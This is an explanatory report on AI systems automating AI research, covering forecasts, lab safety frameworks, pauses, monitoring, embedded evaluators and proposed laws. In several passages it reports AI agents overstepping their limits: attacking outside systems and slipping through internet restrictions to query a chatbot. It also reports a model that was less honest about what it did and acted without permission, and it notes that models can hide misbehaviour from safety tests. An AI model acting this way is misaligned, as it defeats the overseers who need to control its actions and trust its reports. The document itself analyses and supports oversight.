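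Jack Clark's forecast of an about 60 percent chance of AI research without people by the end of 2028 is also still open. He based it on hundreds of public data sources, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to May 5, 2026* (2026). By August, Anthropic had not fully automated any of its research and development. Even full automation could happen without an explosion. If r were below 1, each doubling would take longer than the last even after a lab had automated everything.

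Chan and colleagues extrapolate METR's time horizons and tentatively expect AI to complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. Several forecasts point to dates between 2027 and 2030. Many of them extrapolate the same time horizons and capabilities indexes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. If those measures exaggerate progress on real research, those forecasts will all be too early.

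Forecasters have been wrong about this before. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that collects failed AI forecasts, lists his prediction as wrong. Today's forecasters have far more evidence than he did, including models that already do some of the research. That makes their forecasts more credible, but the evidence that automation will continue is stronger than the evidence about what would happen after it.

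### A jump, a faster rate or a runaway

The same early speed-up can lead to very different outcomes. Suppose that a lab's models used to gain 10 points a year on a capabilities index and now gain 20:

| Outcome | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Lasting faster rate | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Runaway | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

In a one-time jump, agents work through a backlog of improvements that people never had time to make, and then progress returns to its old pace. In a lasting speed-up, agents permanently make part of the research faster but don't keep accelerating it. In a runaway, each better model raises the pace again, even without more staff or chips. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled fits the first two years of every row.

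The source of the gains could be an early sign of whether a jump in the pace of progress will last. If most of the gains come from faster kernels and other work with limited room for improvement, the pace should fall as that room runs out. Continued gains from new architectures, better training data and better choices of experiments would make a lasting increase more likely.

To tell a runaway from a lasting increase in the pace of research, researchers need to know whether the pace keeps rising after they subtract the effect of added people and compute. Cunningham and colleagues want labs to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing and how they split research spending between staff, experiments and agents. With several years of such data, economists could check whether each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the last, and whether the gain in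 research productivity from each index point has risen from 9 percent to above 15 percent.

A randomised experiment like the one in the previous section, in which every team had the same compute but different amounts of agent labour, would provide more evidence. If the teams with the most agents soon ran out of useful experiments, that would count against a runaway speed-up on a fixed supply of chips. If they found ways to learn more from the same compute, the case for a runaway speed-up would be stronger.

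Ord suggests requiring labs to report their generation times, meaning how long each cycle of pretraining and reinforcement learning takes. If AI does most of the work but a cycle still takes several months, progress is more likely to settle at a faster but steady rate. If cycles shrink from months to weeks and then to days, and each still brings a substantial improvement, a runaway speed-up becomes much more plausible.

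Several periods of rising growth rates wouldn't settle the question. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, it would be growing faster than exponentially. But Ord shows that the measure would never reach infinity, even if this pattern continued. The growth rate could also stop rising at any point, for example if labs ran out of ways to shorten their training runs.

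## What has been done to slow or oversee AI-driven research?

A lab that builds models faster has less time to test each one. Suppose it finishes a new model every 24 weeks and spends six of those weeks on safety tests. If AI doubles the pace, the lab must either spend half of each 12-week cycle on the same tests or cut them to three weeks. Release cycles are already short. In autumn 2026, OpenAI had a candidate to succeed GPT-6 Astra less than a month after releasing Astra, according to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

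AI systems are also doing more of the research, and much of that work is hard to check. In their March 2026 paper on measuring research automation, Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Agents can widen the gap by producing more code and experiments than people can review. Researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot mistakes. And if a lab needs far fewer researchers, a handful of people may make all the important decisions.

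Agents can also help oversight keep up with research. They leave detailed logs, and a lab can monitor them around the clock, which few human employees would accept. But safety research may speed up less than other research because its results are harder to measure. An agent can learn in five minutes whether a change helped a small model predict text, but a model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour may pass the same safety tests as one that behaves well.

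### What the safety frameworks promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a document that names dangerous levels of capability and sets out what the company will do when a model reaches them. The 2025 versions included these thresholds for AI research:

| Framework | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | AI does the research without people, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
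| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | AI can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | AI packs two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one year |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | AI speeds up progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

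At the lower threshold, all three frameworks called for better protection of the model's weights against theft. Anthropic also promised to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. At the higher threshold, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for even stronger security, while OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Doubling the pace would roughly meet Anthropic's higher threshold but Google DeepMind's lower one, so the two companies could respond differently to the same measurement.

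OpenAI has probably passed its lower threshold, since almost all the researchers in its internal poll preferred the newest model to a mid-career engineer.

GPT-6 Astra was an early test of OpenAI's promise to halt, though in cybersecurity rather than AI research. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the framework's highest level. It moved work on the model to more secure environments, and about four weeks later it began releasing Astra with a Critical rating, as Kahn reports. OpenAI could argue that it kept its promise by specifying new safeguards, but the highest rating did not lead to a long halt.

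Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to rely more on published risk reports and less on a promise to stop on its own. The new version kept a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and people disagree about whether the company has crossed it. After METR found that Anthropic's pace had about doubled, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold, according to Zvi. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but gave no number of his own, KSL reports.

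Whether Anthropic has passed the threshold in the 2025 definition depends on which speed-up is counted. METR compared October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress in that period was already faster than between 2018 and 2024, as METR's time horizons suggest, Anthropic is further past the threshold than a factor of two implies. If only the speed-up caused by AI counts, METR's figures give about 1.7, which is below the threshold. The uncertainty in the measurement runs from 1.3 to 3, so a company can hardly use the threshold as an alarm.

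Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposed a speed limit that would apply before a lab crossed such a line. The lab would work out how fast it could advance safely with its current procedures, then commit not to go faster. The proposal makes an exception if the lab would fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, and in a close race most labs would be tempted to claim it.

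### Where OpenAI's compute went

OpenAI slowed some of its research in the summer of 2026 after its agents attacked outside systems. On 20 July it shut down the service that models use to run code during training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply, but other research continued.

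OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold in mid-August while staff tested safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring, in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong.

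The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the work it covers. With a fixed number of chips, a lab can therefore do only

1 / 1.2 ≈ 83 percent

as much of the monitored work as before. This slows research a little even when the monitors find nothing.

The security restrictions on Astra led OpenAI to shift compute to other models. In the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the week after 7 August. Compute for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall, according to OpenAI.

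Based on these percentages, total compute fell by only 2 percent. If Astra-class models started with 100 units of compute, they lost 59. The other models gained 85 percent of that, or about 50 units. Since this was a 17.2 percent rise, they must have started with about 293 units. The total therefore went from 393 to 384 units.

The restrictions kept a model with dangerous hacking skills in a secure environment, as intended, but did little to reduce the amount of research. Chips are expensive and researchers have more ideas than they can test, so a team that can't use one model will soon find experiments to run on another. Some of what the team learns will probably help improve the restricted model later, because labs routinely try methods on weaker models first.

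One week of data from one company isn't enough to show how general this is. Some of the growth in other work might have happened anyway, and the missing 15 percent may have gone to projects outside the analysis. Even so, a rule that restricts only the most dangerous models will probably slow a lab much less than the drop in those models' compute suggests. To slow research as a whole, a rule would have to limit total research compute or specify how the lab may use the freed chips, for example by reserving them for safety work. OpenAI says discussions about the pace of AI should cover how to use such compute.

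In September OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models, after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the paused models. In tests, Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. OpenAI planned to train the same base model further, so the cancellation delayed the product more than the research.

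According to OpenAI, the time its researchers spent on documented safety and alignment work also grew by 77 percent, the largest absolute increase of any major research area, and the growth sped up after the July incident. The figure excludes work by agents, which now do so much of the work that human hours alone can't show whether safety research kept up with other areas.

### The September calls to slow down

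Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress within a week of each other in September 2026. Pachocki wrote on 6 September that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared safety standards. He also wanted the labs' safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce them.

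Amodei made his call on 12 September and gives two reasons for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second is that the attack by OpenAI's agents had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

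He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he argued that even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed a three-step plan that does not include stopping training. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which is to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. The third is for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they can find a way to verify it.

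Anthropic has since gone somewhat further on its own. After two incidents reported in July, it had already paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that more than 100 technical employees were moving from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to projects such as alignment.

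Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. The wait will hardly slow the company down. If a new model makes research 20 percent faster than the old one did, the lab loses about 3 days of work by waiting 14 days. Two weeks of extra testing could be well worth that.

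On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman used OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to propose limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Because perplexity misses much of what reinforcement learning adds, the proposal's other evaluations would matter a great deal.

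OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. A shared rule would set every lab back by a similar amount, rather than only the one that pauses.

### Rivals, China and delayed benefits

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all expressed support for Amodei's September essay. Others doubted that it would have any effect. In Das (2026), *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*, Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, argued that business pressure would push the companies to continue and that China might move ahead if the United States stopped. Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of modern cryptography, thought people who believed they could control the speed of the technology were deluding themselves.

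The objection about China is a strong argument only against a long slowdown. American labs could delay by six weeks and probably stay ahead, but Amodei would like an extra year or two, which is much longer than the American lead of three to six months that DeepSeek estimated in April. He therefore wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips while it seeks an agreement with China. Chinese labs also learn from American models and papers, so slower progress in the United States might slow them too, though nobody knows by how much.

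Delay would also hurt people who would benefit from AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Slower progress would leave some patients in the same position. Scientists could keep using existing models while the labs delayed new ones, which would reduce this harm but not eliminate it, and Amodei's argument depends on the labs using the time well.

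Some politicians thought the plan was too weak. Congressman Ro Khanna wanted to ban self-improving AI and introduce criminal penalties for companies whose AI breaks the law, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Another congressman, Ted Lieu, asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents, now and in the future.

Competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law even if they have a good reason, and Amodei had asked the US government for waivers that would let AI companies coordinate on safety (Broadband Breakfast, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, 2026). On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit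 says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

Companies can decide to slow down independently, so the subscribers would need more than similar public statements to prove a conspiracy. Even a weak lawsuit can make lawyers cautious about talks between rivals. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless planned a joint safety standards body for early 2027, according to Zvi. In November, most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

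### What should labs report?

A government can't limit the pace of research without a way to measure it. Chan and colleagues propose 14 kinds of metric, because each is unreliable on its own. Several are cheap to collect, such as the number of researchers, the division of compute, and the share of research spending that goes to compute and other capital rather than staff. Others would show whether people are still in control:

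- how often AI makes or informs high-stakes decisions
- which permissions agents have
- how researchers divide their time
- how many faults in AI-generated work escaped review
- how often AI systems tried to subvert the research process

Some of these metrics are more informative together. If a lab relies on AI for more of its important decisions while reviewers also find more faults in its work, the oversight gap is probably growing. The paper also recommends measuring separately how much AI speeds up safety research and capabilities research. A single figure for the whole lab could double even if safety research hardly sped up.

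Labs may not want to publish such numbers, since rivals could learn from them. The paper therefore suggests that labs report some of the numbers confidentially to governments, which would then publish industry totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide one reckless lab among several careful ones, so officials would still need to see each lab's figures.

OpenAI says the law should require labs, including itself, to track and publicly report their progress toward recursive self-improvement. It repeated the call in November and has published two reports voluntarily. A legal requirement would matter most for labs that publish little, and it could also stop a company from dropping a metric when the results become embarrassing.

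### Evaluators inside the labs

A lab's figures about itself are more credible if an outsider can check the underlying data, as METR did with Anthropic's February risk report. METR criticised the evidence and recommended that Anthropic improve its staff survey and report measures that would give earlier warning.

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for an outside organisation. Amodei compares such evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. He offered evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, and in October Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators*. These terms look stronger than those of METR's 11-week study, from which Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence, but much will depend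 on how the company interprets "narrow".

Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise, because each evaluator gets only the access its assessment needs.

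Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them. Under its terms, Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal.

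Evaluators can find problems under these terms, but they cannot stop a training run. A company that ignores their findings faces no penalty, though it risks damaging its reputation and perhaps losing staff.

### Bills and voluntary commitments

By June 2026 Anthropic had concluded that laws requiring companies to publish their safety practices were no longer enough. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a larger role for government and said Congress should override state laws only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.

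Amodei's November essay outlines such a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes its main elements: risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, and safety thresholds companies must meet before going further. The outline also includes a possible 60-to-90-day wait before a lab may use a powerful new model to develop its successors.

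The 90-day wait would affect research much more than Anthropic's 14-day wait. If a lab trained models as quickly as Anthropic finished its three unreleased ones between July and October, the wait would mean it always did its research with a model about two generations old. The wait would also set a minimum for what Toby Ord calls the generation time, which would rule out the fastest kind of runaway. Enforcement would be difficult because officials would have to know which model a researcher had used for each experiment.

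Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. In November, Casar also named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

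A narrower ban would need a careful definition. A ban only on research done without any human work would forbid nothing that the labs have said they do today, and a company could comply by keeping one person to approve each step. A ban on all use of AI to improve AI would outlaw most of the labs' current coding. A workable law would have to fall somewhere between the two, perhaps by requiring people to make certain decisions. To enforce it, regulators would need the kind of data that Chan and colleagues propose.

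The Sanders and Casar bill had not become law by early December 2026. Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress begins in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, which makes AI legislation more likely, but President Donald Trump could veto it.

The main federal measure for now is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to the Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of these deadlines limits how much research a lab may hand over to AI.
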